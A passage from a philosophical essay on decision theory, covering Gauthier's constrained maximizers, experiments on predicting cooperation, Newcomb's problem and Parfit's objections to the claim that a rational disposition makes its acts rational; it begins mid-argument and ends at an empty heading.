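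Philosophers who use such cases disagree about what the other party has to detect. Parfit's blushes reveal what he believes he will do. David Gauthier, whose story of the two farmers has the same structure, supposes that people can see each other's dispositions. John Broome describes a shepherd who meets a wolf in a narrow pass. The wolf will let the flock through in return for the juiciest lamb. The shepherd would hand it over only after the sheep were safe, but the wolf can tell what he intends. Greene argues that the driver and the wolf need to predict the act, and that beliefs, dispositions and intentions matter to them only as evidence of it. A driver who sees that the traveller sincerely intends to pay, but thinks he will change his mind on his doorstep, has no reason to stop.

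### Gauthier's two kinds of people

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier worked out when a cooperative disposition benefits the person who has it. He was answering the Fool in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who grants that people make agreements but asks whether it might sometimes be reasonable to break one.

A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for her, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as this leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated. With everyone else, she acts like a straightforward maximizer.

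Suppose people from a mixed population meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier sets the payoff at 1 for exploiting a cooperative partner and 0 for being exploited. Mutual cooperation gives each player *u*₂ and mutual defection gives each *u*₁, where 0 < *u*₁ < *u*₂ < 1.

If everyone could read everyone else perfectly, constrained maximizers would cooperate with one another, nobody would exploit them, and they would clearly do better. If nobody could read anyone, a person's disposition would have no effect on how others treated her, and straightforward maximizers would do better. Gauthier thinks real people are in between, or "translucent". He uses three quantities:

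- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one when they meet.

Everyone gets *u*₁ unless something else happens. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability *r*, and they cooperate with probability *p*, which raises her payoff by *u*₂ − *u*₁. She meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − *r*, who exploits her with probability *q*, and then she loses the *u*₁ she would otherwise have had. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *u*₁ whenever she meets a constrained one and exploits her. The expected payoffs are:

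- Constrained: *u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*qu*₁
- Straightforward: *u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁)

The constrained maximizer does better when the first is larger than the second. Subtracting *u*₁ from both, moving the loss from exploitation to the other side and dividing by *rq*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/[*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)]

The first term on the right compares what a person can gain by exploiting a partner with what both can gain by cooperating. The second reflects the danger of meeting an exploiter, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

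If *u*₁ is 1/3 and *u*₂ is 2/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*. *p* must therefore be more than eleven times *q* when one person in ten is constrained, more than three times *q* when half the population is, and more than about twice *q* when nearly everyone is.

With the same payoffs, and with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, people can expect the following:

| Share who are constrained | Payoff to a constrained maximizer | Payoff to a straightforward maximizer |
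|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.333 | 0.360 |
| 33⅓% | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 50% | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| 80% | 0.533 | 0.440 |

A person who wants the higher payoff therefore has a reason to become constrained if more than one-third of the people around her are, and a reason not to if fewer are. In a town of straightforward maximizers, she would have nobody to cooperate with and would lose out each time she misjudged one of them. The advice to be a cooperative sort of person is therefore good only where enough other people are cooperative.

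A follower of CDT can accept all of this, because people's dispositions affect how others treat them. (Gauthier also claims that the acts that express the better disposition are rational, which doesn't follow from the algebra.) But the condition is hard to meet, and whether anyone meets it depends on how well people can read each other's dispositions.

### How well people read each other

The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and told them they would each play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Each group then talked for 30 minutes. The players could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce their promises. Each player then made her choices and predicted what the other two would do, which gave 198 predictions. A player earned $3 for defecting against a cooperator,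 $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. These payoffs are three times those in Gauthier's example.

The predictions were better than chance, although anyone who meant to defect had a good reason to hide it. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and combined them with the original and two earlier replications. Two of the new studies found some skill at prediction and one found none. Across all six studies, with nearly 1,400 predictions, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when her partner cooperated as when he defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). The results varied a good deal from study to study. The analysis left out players who openly said they would defect, whose partners always believed them.

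This odds ratio sets a limit on *p*/*q*. A constrained maximizer cooperates only if she expects her partner to cooperate, so *q* is the chance that she expects this of a defector, and *p* is at most the chance that she expects it of a cooperator. When guesses are better than chance, the ratio of those two chances is smaller than the odds ratio. So if people are as good at predicting cooperation as the combined estimate suggests, *p*/*q* is below 2.19, but with Gauthier's payoffs and an evenly divided population it would have to be above 3.

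In practice, it would be even lower. Someone with this level of skill who trusts 80% of cooperators will also trust about 65% of defectors. If two cooperators judge each other independently, they will both trust each other only 64% of the time, which makes *p* slightly smaller than *q*.

Gauthier's argument can survive this, because the payoffs matter too. If mutual cooperation is worth 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1, *p*/*q* needs to exceed only 1.25 in an evenly divided population. People with the skill that Sparks and colleagues measured could achieve that if partners tended to form the same impression of each other. A good character is therefore most likely to benefit the person who has it where cooperation achieves a lot and cheating adds little, as in a rescue from the desert. Strangers who have talked for half an hour also know less about each other than neighbours do. In one of the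 earlier replications, the few players who already knew each other made no mistakes, though in one of the new studies acquaintance didn't seem to help.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes without telling them that a game would follow. The students later guessed how the others had treated them in the game, and 109 of their 206 guesses were right, compared with about 108 expected by chance. They seem to have based their guesses largely on their own choices, since 87% of the guesses matched the choice the guesser had just made towards the same person.

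The two kinds of study differed in what people talked about. Players who know that a game is coming can discuss it and make promises, so their partners may be detecting lies rather than a general tendency to defect. The announced game is the better comparison for the traveller in the desert, because the driver hears his promise. Small talk is a better guide to what colleagues learn about each other before anything important is at stake.

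Photographs reveal even less about who will cooperate. In *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) showed 300 people the faces of players from an earlier experiment and paid them for correct guesses about who had cooperated. Half the faces belonged to cooperators, and the guesses were right 50.8% of the time.

In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (2024), Schniter and Shields had 422 people predict the choices of 94 players in a repeated game. Some saw a short video of each player, some saw a photograph, some were told only the player's gender, and some got only an identification number. Those who saw faces predicted first-round choices no better than those told only the gender. Gender was useful because 86% of the women cooperated in that round, compared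 with 61% of the men.

If strangers judge a man by his sex, they will trust him no more after he has worked hard to become reliable than they did before. He is in the same position as the chooser with a dot on her forehead. Learning what the players had done in the first round, however, improved the predictions in every group.

### Whether imitation is cheaper

If people reward those who seem cooperative, a good imitator can get the benefits of trust and also keep the $100. Imitation should then spread until seeming cooperative is no longer evidence of being cooperative. The game theorist Ken Binmore and others have pressed this objection against Gauthier. A plan to adopt a disposition and then act against it is more likely to work on a tired driver than on a good brain scanner, which would probably detect it.

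Frank argues that sympathy and guilt make people cooperate even when they lose out by it, and also produce expressions that are hard to fake. But Manson and colleagues explain why difficulty alone isn't enough to keep those expressions reliable. If a trustworthy face came easily to cooperators but took defectors a lot of effort, any mutation that let a defector produce it as easily as a cooperator would spread.

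Manson and colleagues' results suggest that a successful imitator might be callous and manipulative. After accounting for how the guessers themselves had played, they found that guessers expected more cooperation from students who scored high on a scale of these traits. The researchers suggest that such people may have a convincing charm.

As imitators improve, though, their partners have more reason to be careful. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between the two abilities. Each side may have to keep improving just to stay level, or one may pull ahead. Manson and colleagues mention a third possibility, in which people cooperate often and exploit each other occasionally. That would also explain why people in the experiments are a little better than chance at spotting cheats. Cheats would have died out if they were easy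 to spot, but nobody would bother to look for them if looking never worked.

In Gauthier's model, better imitators would do harm by raising *q*. With his payoffs and *p* at 0.8, raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the tipping point from one-third of the population to 60%, so being constrained would no longer be the better choice in an evenly divided town. If people responded by trusting less, *q* would fall again, but so would *p*.

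The objection is strongest as a claim about populations over many generations. A person deciding what to be like can't rely on a mutation to make her a better imitator. Imitation is easier for her than honesty only if she is good at it and can keep it up with people who know her well. Parfit's traveller would be better off as an imitator, but his blushing gives him away. Gauthier's argument therefore gives the best liars the weakest reason to become honest, which is awkward for him because he is trying to answer the Fool.

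### When people meet again

A much simpler reason to pay the driver is that she might tell people if he doesn't. If he lives in a small town and his car is unreliable, he may need another lift next month. Paying $100 will then help cause the next rescue, so CDT recommends paying without any appeal to dispositions.

Suppose two people play Gauthier's game repeatedly, with a chance *d* after each round that they will play again. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting from then on. Continued cooperation has an expected total payoff of (2/3)/(1 − *d*). A player who defects now gets 1 in this round and 1/3 in every later one, for an expected total of 1 + (1/3)*d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if *d* is 1/2 or more, so both players have an ordinary causal reason to cooperate when another round is more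 likely than not.

Actual players follow this logic only loosely. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) reviewed experiments on repeated games and found that the theory is good at predicting the situations in which people cooperate, but worse at predicting their strategies when the number of rounds is open-ended. According to *Facing the Grim Truth*, a significant proportion of players always defect even when another round is likely enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

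People learn from how others behave. In a trust game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to give back. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 studies, with over 8,000 participants, in which people played with the same partner more than once. The findings suggest that the partner's conduct influences how trust develops.

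Reputation probably explains much of everyday honesty, and may even explain some of the cooperation in games that people play only once. Sparks and colleagues suspect that students who have just spent half an hour talking to others from their university don't quite believe that the game has no consequences. In other experiments, pictures of eyes on the wall have made anonymous players more generous. So some of the cooperators in these studies may just have been protecting their reputations.

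But repetition doesn't always give people a reason to cooperate. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to gain by cooperating in it. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gauthier's first farmer is leaving for Florida, and Parfit's traveller may never see the driver again. Each needs someone to trust him to do his part when no future dealings depend on it.

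A good record may still help, because the driver can use it to predict how he will behave this time. If she has heard that he always pays his debts, she will probably stop. But if he kept his record clean only to get lifts, and has now decided to leave the area, she will be wrong about him and he will keep the $100. She would do better to find out how he has behaved when he thought nobody would hear about it.

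### Being the kind of person who hits back

People can sometimes benefit from being disposed to harm others. Imagine a shopkeeper whose neighbour is about to move away and is tempted to dump his old furniture behind her shop. Clearing it would cost her $100. Suing him would cost him a good deal, but it would also cost her another $200 that she wouldn't get back. Once he has dumped the furniture and left, suing him would only make her poorer.

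Suppose there is a 40% chance that he dumps it if he thinks she will let it go, and a 5% chance if he thinks she is the type to sue. If he knows her type, her expected loss is 0.4 × $100 = $40 if she is forgiving and 0.05 × $300 = $15 if she is vengeful. With these costs, a vengeful disposition saves her money as long as it cuts the chance of dumping by more than two-thirds.

The honest traveller pays after his disposition has got him home, whereas the shopkeeper sues only if her disposition has failed to protect her. If the neighbour could read her perfectly and cared about the consequences, she would never have to go to court, and her disposition would have no downside. Like most threats, hers fails Gauthier's test for commitments, so by his standard she shouldn't sue. Kavka, who devised the toxin puzzle, also wrote about "special deterrent situations", and Greene cites him as another philosopher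 who thinks others must detect an intention.

A disposition to retaliate also has dangers that a disposition to pay one's debts doesn't. It works only on people who notice it and can change what they do. A neighbour who never thinks about the consequences will dump the furniture anyway, and when she sues, both of them are worse off. If she is mistaken about who did it, she will sue an innocent man. The same temperament is useful to a bully, who gets his way because people know he would rather suffer than back down. If two such people meet and neither has recognised the other, each will do worse than if he had been willing to back down.

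### Predictors with aims of their own

The neighbour wants to get rid of some furniture, and the driver wants $100. Their aims determine what they do with their predictions. If the detour costs the driver $40 in time and petrol, she should stop whenever she thinks the traveller is more than 40% likely to pay. If it costs $90, she should stop only if she is more than 90% sure. A driver who likes company might stop for anyone, in which case the traveller would gain nothing by being honest. Even a perfectly accurate predictor may therefore give a person no reason to change their disposition.

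Economists have found the same structure in monetary policy. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, recounts an example from Broome in which a government decides whether to expand the money supply while the public tries to guess what it will do:

| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government doesn't expand | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
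| Government expands | More employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

Whatever the public expects, the government does better by expanding. The public can work this out, so it expects expansion, and the country gets inflation. If everyone knew the government would hold back, it could have the second-best result instead. People try to predict the government correctly because their plans depend on it, not because they want to reward virtue.

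Weber applies game theory to Newcomb's problem by making the predictor a player that wants to be right. The predictor first puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box or leaves it empty. The chooser then takes one box or both without knowing whether the money is there. She believes there is some chance, *w*, that the predictor will see her choice before the boxes are opened and be able to change the opaque box's contents. The predictor loses a point if the final contents don't match her choice.

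If it gets the chance to make a change, it will therefore make sure that the box is full if she has taken only that one and empty if she has taken both. Let *X* be the amount it put there to begin with. Then, for a chooser who values each dollar equally:

- One-boxing is worth $1,000,000*w* + (1 − *w*)*X*
- Two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − *w*)*X*

The *X* terms are the same, so she should take one box if *w* is at least 0.001. If the predictor knows how likely she thinks a late change is, it can work out what she will do, fill the box accordingly, and always be right. Its accuracy follows from what it wants and what it knows about her, so we don't need to assume a long record of success. If people's values of *w* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a predictor that knows nothing about the individual chooser can be right 99.9% of the time by predicting that everyone will one-box.

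The model still allows for a chooser the predictor can't predict. Suppose she is a gambler who values an extra $1,000 more if she already has a million. For some values of *w*, she will take both boxes if she expects the opaque one to be full, and only the opaque one if she expects it to be empty. Then no fixed choice of contents will match what she does, much as with the contrary chooser and the transparent boxes.

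Weber's proposed resolution of the paradox changes the problem. His one-boxer leaves the $1,000 because her choice might still cause the million to be there, and a causal decision theorist would do the same at those odds. In the usual problem, the contents are already fixed, so anyone who believes this must set *w* at zero. In Weber's model she then takes both boxes, the predictor foresees it, and she gets $1,000, whereas someone who wrongly thought there was a 1% chance of a late change would get the million.

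## Whether a good disposition makes its acts rational

The traveller in the desert gets a lift only if he is the sort of man who pays, but once he is home, paying costs him $100 and brings him nothing. Philosophers on both sides can agree that he would be wise to become that sort of man. They disagree about whether he acts wisely when he hands over the money. The argument that he does has three premises and a conclusion:

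1. It is rational for him to adopt the disposition to pay.
2. Someone with that disposition pays when he gets home.
3. If it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to perform the acts that express it.
4. So it is rational for him to pay when he gets home.

The third premise, the transfer principle, implies that a woman who had good reason to become a one-boxer on Sunday has good reason to leave the $1,000 behind on Tuesday. James Joyce wishes he were the one-boxing type but would take both boxes anyway, so he has to reject the principle.

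The principle isn't obviously true, so it needs an argument and probably some limits. A nervous flyer might sensibly take a sedative that also makes her agree to anything a stranger suggests, but that wouldn't make it sensible for her to buy a timeshare from the man in the next seat. A defender can answer that her agreeableness was no part of the reason to take the sedative, whereas the traveller got home because he was ready to pay.

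### Gauthier's argument and its limits

Gauthier derives the principle from his view that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well a person's life goes if she uses it. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, so the farmer retiring to Florida acts rationally when he returns his neighbour's help.

An objector will say this shows only that it can be rational to make oneself deliberate irrationally. Gauthier thinks the objection relies on a parallel with belief. A belief can be profitable but false, because truth is a standard that doesn't depend on how anyone forms beliefs. The objector assumes that acts also have an independent standard, which Gauthier calls success. An act is successful if it is part of the best life open to the agent from that moment on. If acts ought to meet this standard, a way of deliberating that recommends unsuccessful acts is mistaken,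 even if it is useful. Gauthier denies that acts ought to meet it. He thinks whether an act is rational depends on the deliberation behind it, and whether that deliberation is rational depends on how it affects the agent's life.

Gauthier complains that the objector's theory sometimes defeats the agent's own aim, but his own theory does this too, and more often than he first hoped. He used to hold that if someone had good reason to make a threat, and it failed in a way she had allowed for, she should carry it out. He defended nuclear deterrence on these grounds in 1984. In *Assure and Threaten* he withdraws the defence, because someone whose threat fails learns that threatening was not her best course, though she had believed it was. Someone who has to honour an assurance usually learns that giving it was her best course, since her neighbour helped her because of it.

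This is why he came to compare keeping a commitment with never having made one. The comparison causes a problem when promises are risky. Suppose a farmer's life goes at level 5 if neither he nor his neighbour helps the other. If they help each other, he has an 80% chance of ending up at 8 and a 20% chance of ending up at 0, and he will know which before he has to do his share. Exchanging help is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to him, which is better than 5. But if he is unlucky, keeping his promise leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so by this comparison he shouldn't keep it.

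The farmer could promise to return his neighbour's help on the condition that he is lucky. The neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 0 if he helps and gets nothing back, and 9 if he doesn't help. With a 0.8 chance that the farmer is lucky, the conditional promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, which is less than 9, so he will refuse. Only an unconditional promise would persuade him, and a farmer who accepts Gauthier's test can't sincerely make one.

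Gauthier's solution is to let people commit to policies. Over ten such exchanges, the farmer can expect a total of 64 instead of 50. When an exchange goes badly, he can still keep his promise, because he is better off than if he had never had the policy. A firm might similarly punish every competitor that undercuts it, even when doing so loses money in a particular case.

The policy can't include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the person who carried it out. If the threat failed and she carried it out, the harm would outweigh everything the policy had gained her. So a rational person can't sincerely make such a threat, even when it would very probably protect her. Gauthier admits that rationality is a handicap in these cases. He thinks no theory could guarantee that acting on one's reasons looks best from every point in time.

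### The bomb and the coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that Gauthier can't narrow the principle enough to make it believable without losing his defence of keeping promises.

Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb and would rather set it off than let anyone defy him, so he can make the other man his slave. The other man can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, who ignores threats whatever the consequences. This works well, since nobody then has a reason to threaten him. But the threat-fulfiller has a momentary lapse and announces that he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

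The threat-ignorer had excellent reasons to become disposed to ignore threats. If those reasons make it rational to act on the disposition, he should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier accepted this conclusion in *Morals by Agreement*. He later said that acting on a disposition is rational only if the person still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. A man who is about to die because of his disposition will normally no longer have reason to believe this.

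Parfit therefore adds that the man would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer. The disposition has given him extra years, so his life has gone better because of it, even if he dies today. The revised principle again implies that he should keep the coconut. Gauthier's ban on apocalyptic threats doesn't help, because the man has still gained more from his policy than he is about to lose by it. Parfit also supposes that a rescue party has just landed, so the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. It is very hard to see why he should die out of loyalty to a disposition he no longer needs.

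Deciding to ignore threats unless ignoring them would be fatal would not have served him better, because a man with a bomb who knew about that exception would simply make fatal threats. Gauthier says that any exception might have made the disposition less valuable in advance. An exception for predictions already made would likewise ruin a disposition to take one box.

Parfit considers one more version of the principle, that it is rational to act on a disposition as long as having it *now* makes one's life go better. This version lets the man on the island give up the coconut, but it also lets the traveller keep his $100, because being trustworthy stopped benefiting him when he reached his front door. In Parfit's view, Gauthier has shown at most that being trustworthy benefits people while they are making agreements. It may no longer benefit them when they have to keep those agreements, unless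 they are also negotiating new ones.

The one-boxer is in a similar position to the traveller. On Tuesday, after the scan, her disposition can no longer benefit her, and acting on it would cost her $1,000. Losing $1,000 isn't a disaster, so a defender of one-boxing might say that the principle fails only when acting on the disposition would be ruinous. That restriction would exclude the coconut case, but the defender would have to explain why a past benefit is a reason to give up $1,000 if it isn't a reason to give up one's life.

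### The robber and the drug

Parfit takes his other example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who asked how to answer an armed robber. The robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily but wildly irrational. Threats can no longer influence him, and he is in no state to call the police, so the robber has little to gain from staying or from killing anyone. While the drug lasts, the man hits his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them.

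Everyone in this debate agrees that the man should take the drug. Gauthier said that the crazy acts it causes were rational too, since they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit replied that if the acts do some good, they can be rational on any theory. He changed the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, but it still expresses a disposition that is protecting the children, so it is rational by the transfer principle. Even Hume, who put almost no limits on what people could reasonably want, required rational acts to aim at what the person wants.

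The change to the story also answers a game theorist's version of Gauthier's reply, which a reader made in a discussion of such cases on the forum LessWrong. He argued that people's real aim is to make the other side believe they are irrational. Once the other side believes this and adapts, the supposedly irrational strategy becomes the best response. In Parfit's version, the robber has already adapted when the man reaches for the matches.

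Gauthier's argument from deliberation suggests a better defence of the transfer principle. The argument concerns ways of deliberating, and a man who burns his work in order to keep it is hardly deliberating at all. So the principle could be restricted to acts that someone reasons her way to. This would exclude the manuscript case but not the coconut case, since the threat-ignorer may reason quite clearly from his policy to an act that leads to his death.

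### Whether acts are part of a policy or a side effect of it

In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Frederick Kroon describes a view of nuclear weapons that became influential in the 1950s. Its supporters accepted that fighting a full nuclear war would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but they thought a serious threat to fight one could be rational, precisely because the war would be so terrible. They judged whether a threat was rational separately from whether it would be rational to carry it out.

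David Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate and irrational to do it. Gauthier, who later changed his mind about deterrence, replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. He reasoned that calling an act irrational means saying it shouldn't happen, but a person who adopts the policy has accepted that it should.

Parfit thinks this confuses two senses of "should". When a person adopts a policy with some bad effects, she accepts that things should be such that those effects occur, but she doesn't have to approve of them. The policy also doesn't need the acts themselves, which Parfit calls "unwelcome side-effects". The intention to retaliate protects the country, and the disposition to pay gets the traveller home. If paying were itself necessary for getting home, it would be good for him, and nobody would need the transfer principle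 to justify it.

This is convincing for an observer but a little odd for the traveller. He can treat a hangover as a side effect of last night's party because he doesn't have to decide whether to have it, but he does have to decide whether to pay the driver waiting at his door. Thinking of payment as an unfortunate consequence of his character gives him no reason to go and get the money. He may still pay, from habit or because the thought of keeping the money disgusts him. In the second case he has an ordinary reason to pay, so the transfer principle is again unnecessary.

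### Whether a useful theory is a true one

Gauthier once defended his theory by claiming that people would do better if they believed it. To assess this claim, Parfit compares Gauthier's theory with the standard self-interest theory, on which the rational act is the one that can be expected to benefit the agent most. Gauthier assumed that people who accept the standard theory will always choose such acts, which would make them untrustworthy and cause them to miss out on good agreements.

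But adopting a disposition is also an act. If being trustworthy would be best for a woman, then on the standard theory she should become trustworthy if she can, even though some of the acts that follow will be irrational. She can't follow the theory perfectly, because she will either fail to adopt the best disposition or adopt it and later act on it. So the two theories recommend the same character and differ only over whether its acts are rational when they leave her worse off.

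Gauthier's theory would have an advantage if people could become trustworthy only by believing that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. But a useful belief can be false. Parfit reports a dilemma from Shelly Kagan. Suppose that, under the standard theory, it is rational to believe Gauthier's. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two contradict each other. If the standard theory is false, we can't rely on it as a reason to accept Gauthier's.

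Gauthier imagines a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and he agrees that the beliefs would still be false. Parfit adds that if the demon rewarded people for believing that only a man called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally, this would not become true. Useful beliefs can also contradict one another, since one person may benefit from a belief and another from its opposite.

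Kagan's dilemma defeats an argument that starts from the standard theory, but not the argument about deliberation, which starts from the premise that acts have no standard of success of their own. A defender of that argument has to answer the coconut example instead.

### "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?"

A less philosophical argument for one-boxing is that everyone in Newcomb's problem wants money, and one-boxers predictably leave with far more of it. One-boxers say that if two-boxing is rational, two-boxers should be able to explain why they end up so much poorer.

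Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the philosophers who developed causal decision theory, replied in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards irrational behaviour, irrational people will get rich. Lewis said in 1981 that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because the million wasn't there when they chose. One-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them better options.

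A predictor that is right 90% of the time, dealing with a thousand people of each kind, produces these results:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people take one box | 900 get $1,000,000 | 100 get $0 | $900,000 |
| 1,000 people take both | 100 get $1,001,000 | 900 get $1,000 | $101,000 |

In each of the two middle columns, the people who took both boxes got $1,000 more than those who took one. Their average is lower because most of them are in the column where the box was empty. Similarly, a man who inherits a million dollars and burns $1,000 of it is still richer than a woman who inherits $1,000 and keeps it all, but that doesn't make burning the money a good idea.

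A one-boxer will object that heirs don't get their money because of how they would handle it, whereas the predictor filled the boxes according to what each person was going to do. It therefore seems unfair to treat the contents as luck. If the predictor is perfect, two of the table's cells are also empty. Nobody has ever left with $1,001,000, so two-boxers have to rely on what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently. They are entitled to do that, but the one-boxer can reply that all the actual results favor one-boxing.

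If she is an evidential decision theorist, the records would stop helping her once both boxes are transparent. Evidential decision theory (EDT) then also recommends taking both, and its followers also end up poor. Gibbard and Harper used such a case to defend causal decision theory (CDT). It shows that the argument from wealth, if it is good, counts against EDT as well as CDT. The argument favours people who take a visible million and leave a visible $1,000 beside it, as some theories built on the best disposition recommend.

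Wealth also depends on who hands out the money. The demon in Newcomb's Revenge makes two-boxers rich and one-boxers poor, and one-boxers don't think this refutes their view.

Still, the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality can be used to defend two-boxing but not to argue for it, because it assumes that taking one box is irrational. The predictor rewards people for being about to take one box, and a one-boxer could equally describe that as rewarding good sense.

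### What rationality is for

Richard Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an essay on LessWrong, gives clearer examples of irrationality being rewarded. In one, a demon scans people's brains and tortures everyone who meets some minimum standard of rationality. It would then be better to fall below the standard, but doing so wouldn't count as rational thinking.

Chappell criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who advises looking first at which agents leave with the most money and then working out from this what is reasonable. Yudkowsky adds that a rational person may envy someone else's genes but should never envy their mere choice, since she could have made it herself. In his example, the two-boxer Rachel envies the one-boxer Irene. Chappell says that Yudkowsky has misidentified what Rachel wants, which is to have Irene's disposition when the predictor looks at her and then take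 both boxes. She wouldn't want to make Irene's choice with everything else left the same, since she thinks that would cost her $1,000.

Several readers answered that the demon is irrelevant because it punishes people for how they think, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do, for whatever reason. A person who would take one box because she hates the number two gets the million, just as a person with a sophisticated theory does. But the reply doesn't deal with Chappell's other example, a version of Parfit's island in which Tom threatens to blow up his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Tom also cares only about what Joe will do, not how he decides.

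Another reader suggested defining a rational act as one that arranges for the best expected winnings, so that rationality and winning would always go together. But the same reader recognized that a person might lose money for being one kind of agent rather than another, which she doesn't control. A standard that counted this against her would no longer measure how well she makes decisions.

Parfit makes a similar point about reasoning. Gauthier wanted a theory on which practical rationality is less often a curse, but he thought no theory could stop good reasoning from being a curse when somebody punishes it. Parfit replies that a theory could easily do this by counting reasoning as good whenever it benefits the reasoner, but nobody would think that an improvement. If we don't mind that good reasoning is sometimes punished, it is unclear why we should mind that rational action is sometimes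 punished.

A defender of Gauthier could reply that reasoning about facts must fit the facts, whether or not that benefits the reasoner, while practical reasoning seems to have no purpose except to serve her aims. If it regularly frustrates them, it is flawed. Parfit would say that its purpose is to identify the act she has most reason to do, and that a predictor's response to her character is a fact about the world, like bad weather.

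The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that disputes like the one between Parfit and Gauthier often come from larger disagreements about how rational action, rational agency and the good are related. He thinks philosophers have studied these larger disagreements far less systematically than the corresponding ones in ethics. Gauthier derives the rational act from a good way of deliberating, while Parfit derives it from what would be good and treats a person's character as one more thing that can have good or bad effects.

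### Whether the two sides are talking past each other

Perhaps the two sides don't disagree, if one is judging agents and the other is judging acts. *Why one-box?*, a post on LessWrong, develops this idea in a dialogue between a one-boxer and someone who can't decide. The undecided speaker says that a two-boxer can agree that rationality is about winning, that one-boxers win, and that a good theory would have its followers take one box whenever the prediction hasn't been made yet. The two-boxer only denies that the act of taking one box deserves the credit. On her view, an act gets credit for the winnings it causes, and most of the million is due to the kind of agent someone was when the predictor looked.

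On this account, two-boxers who call Newcomb's problem unfair are raising a real objection rather than making excuses. They mean that something other than the decision affects the payout, so the agent who wins isn't the one who makes the winning decision.

The diagnosis fits some arguments very well. Someone who says that one-boxers have the better character may fully agree with someone who says that two-boxing is the better act. To check, one can ask both to drop the word "rational" and say which type of agent they would like to have been, which act would bring them more money given what is in the box, and which act would be better news. They may give the same three answers.

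As one reader of the post pointed out, two-boxers think that a person facing the problem should actually take both boxes, while one-boxers think she should leave one behind. These recommendations differ however they are worded, so at least part of the disagreement is real.

Another reader tried to settle the question by raising the stakes. Suppose the predictor spares the chooser's daughter if it expects the chooser to take one box. Would she still take the extra $1,000? The two-boxer answers that her daughter's fate depends on what type of agent she was, and she can't change that now. Many people will find this chilling, but it's the same argument as before, and the higher stakes don't weaken it.

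The example does show how little a two-boxer loses by ignoring her own theory. Under an averaging rule like the one Stern considered, she should take both boxes only if she is almost certain of CDT. So if she hesitates over her daughter, that may show only that she isn't certain of CDT, not that she has a new reason to think it wrong.

A different reply is that two-boxers, not one-boxers, make too much of dispositions. In an imagined world, people choose by pressing one of two buttons, but they suffer from involuntary muscle spasms. Some intend to press the button for both boxes, but a spasm sends their hand to the other one. The predictor foresees the spasms and puts a million in the box for these involuntary one-boxers, so they get rich despite having the dispositions of two-boxers. The lesson is supposed to be that all that matters is which button a person presses, since she can control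 that but not who she used to be.

This predictor, like the driver in the desert, does treat character only as evidence. But the example of the spasms supports the wrong conclusion. Somebody whose hand jerks towards the one-box button hasn't chosen anything, so her million can hardly show that choosing one box is wise. The same predictor might make left-handed babies rich if the one-box button were on the left and they hit it first when they waved their arms, but right-handed babies would have made no mistake.

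The example also doesn't show that pressing the button influences the prediction, since whatever causes the spasm leads to both the press and the prediction. If spasms decided everything, becoming a one-boxer beforehand would be as useless as it is for the woman with the dot on her forehead.

### Two standards that conflict

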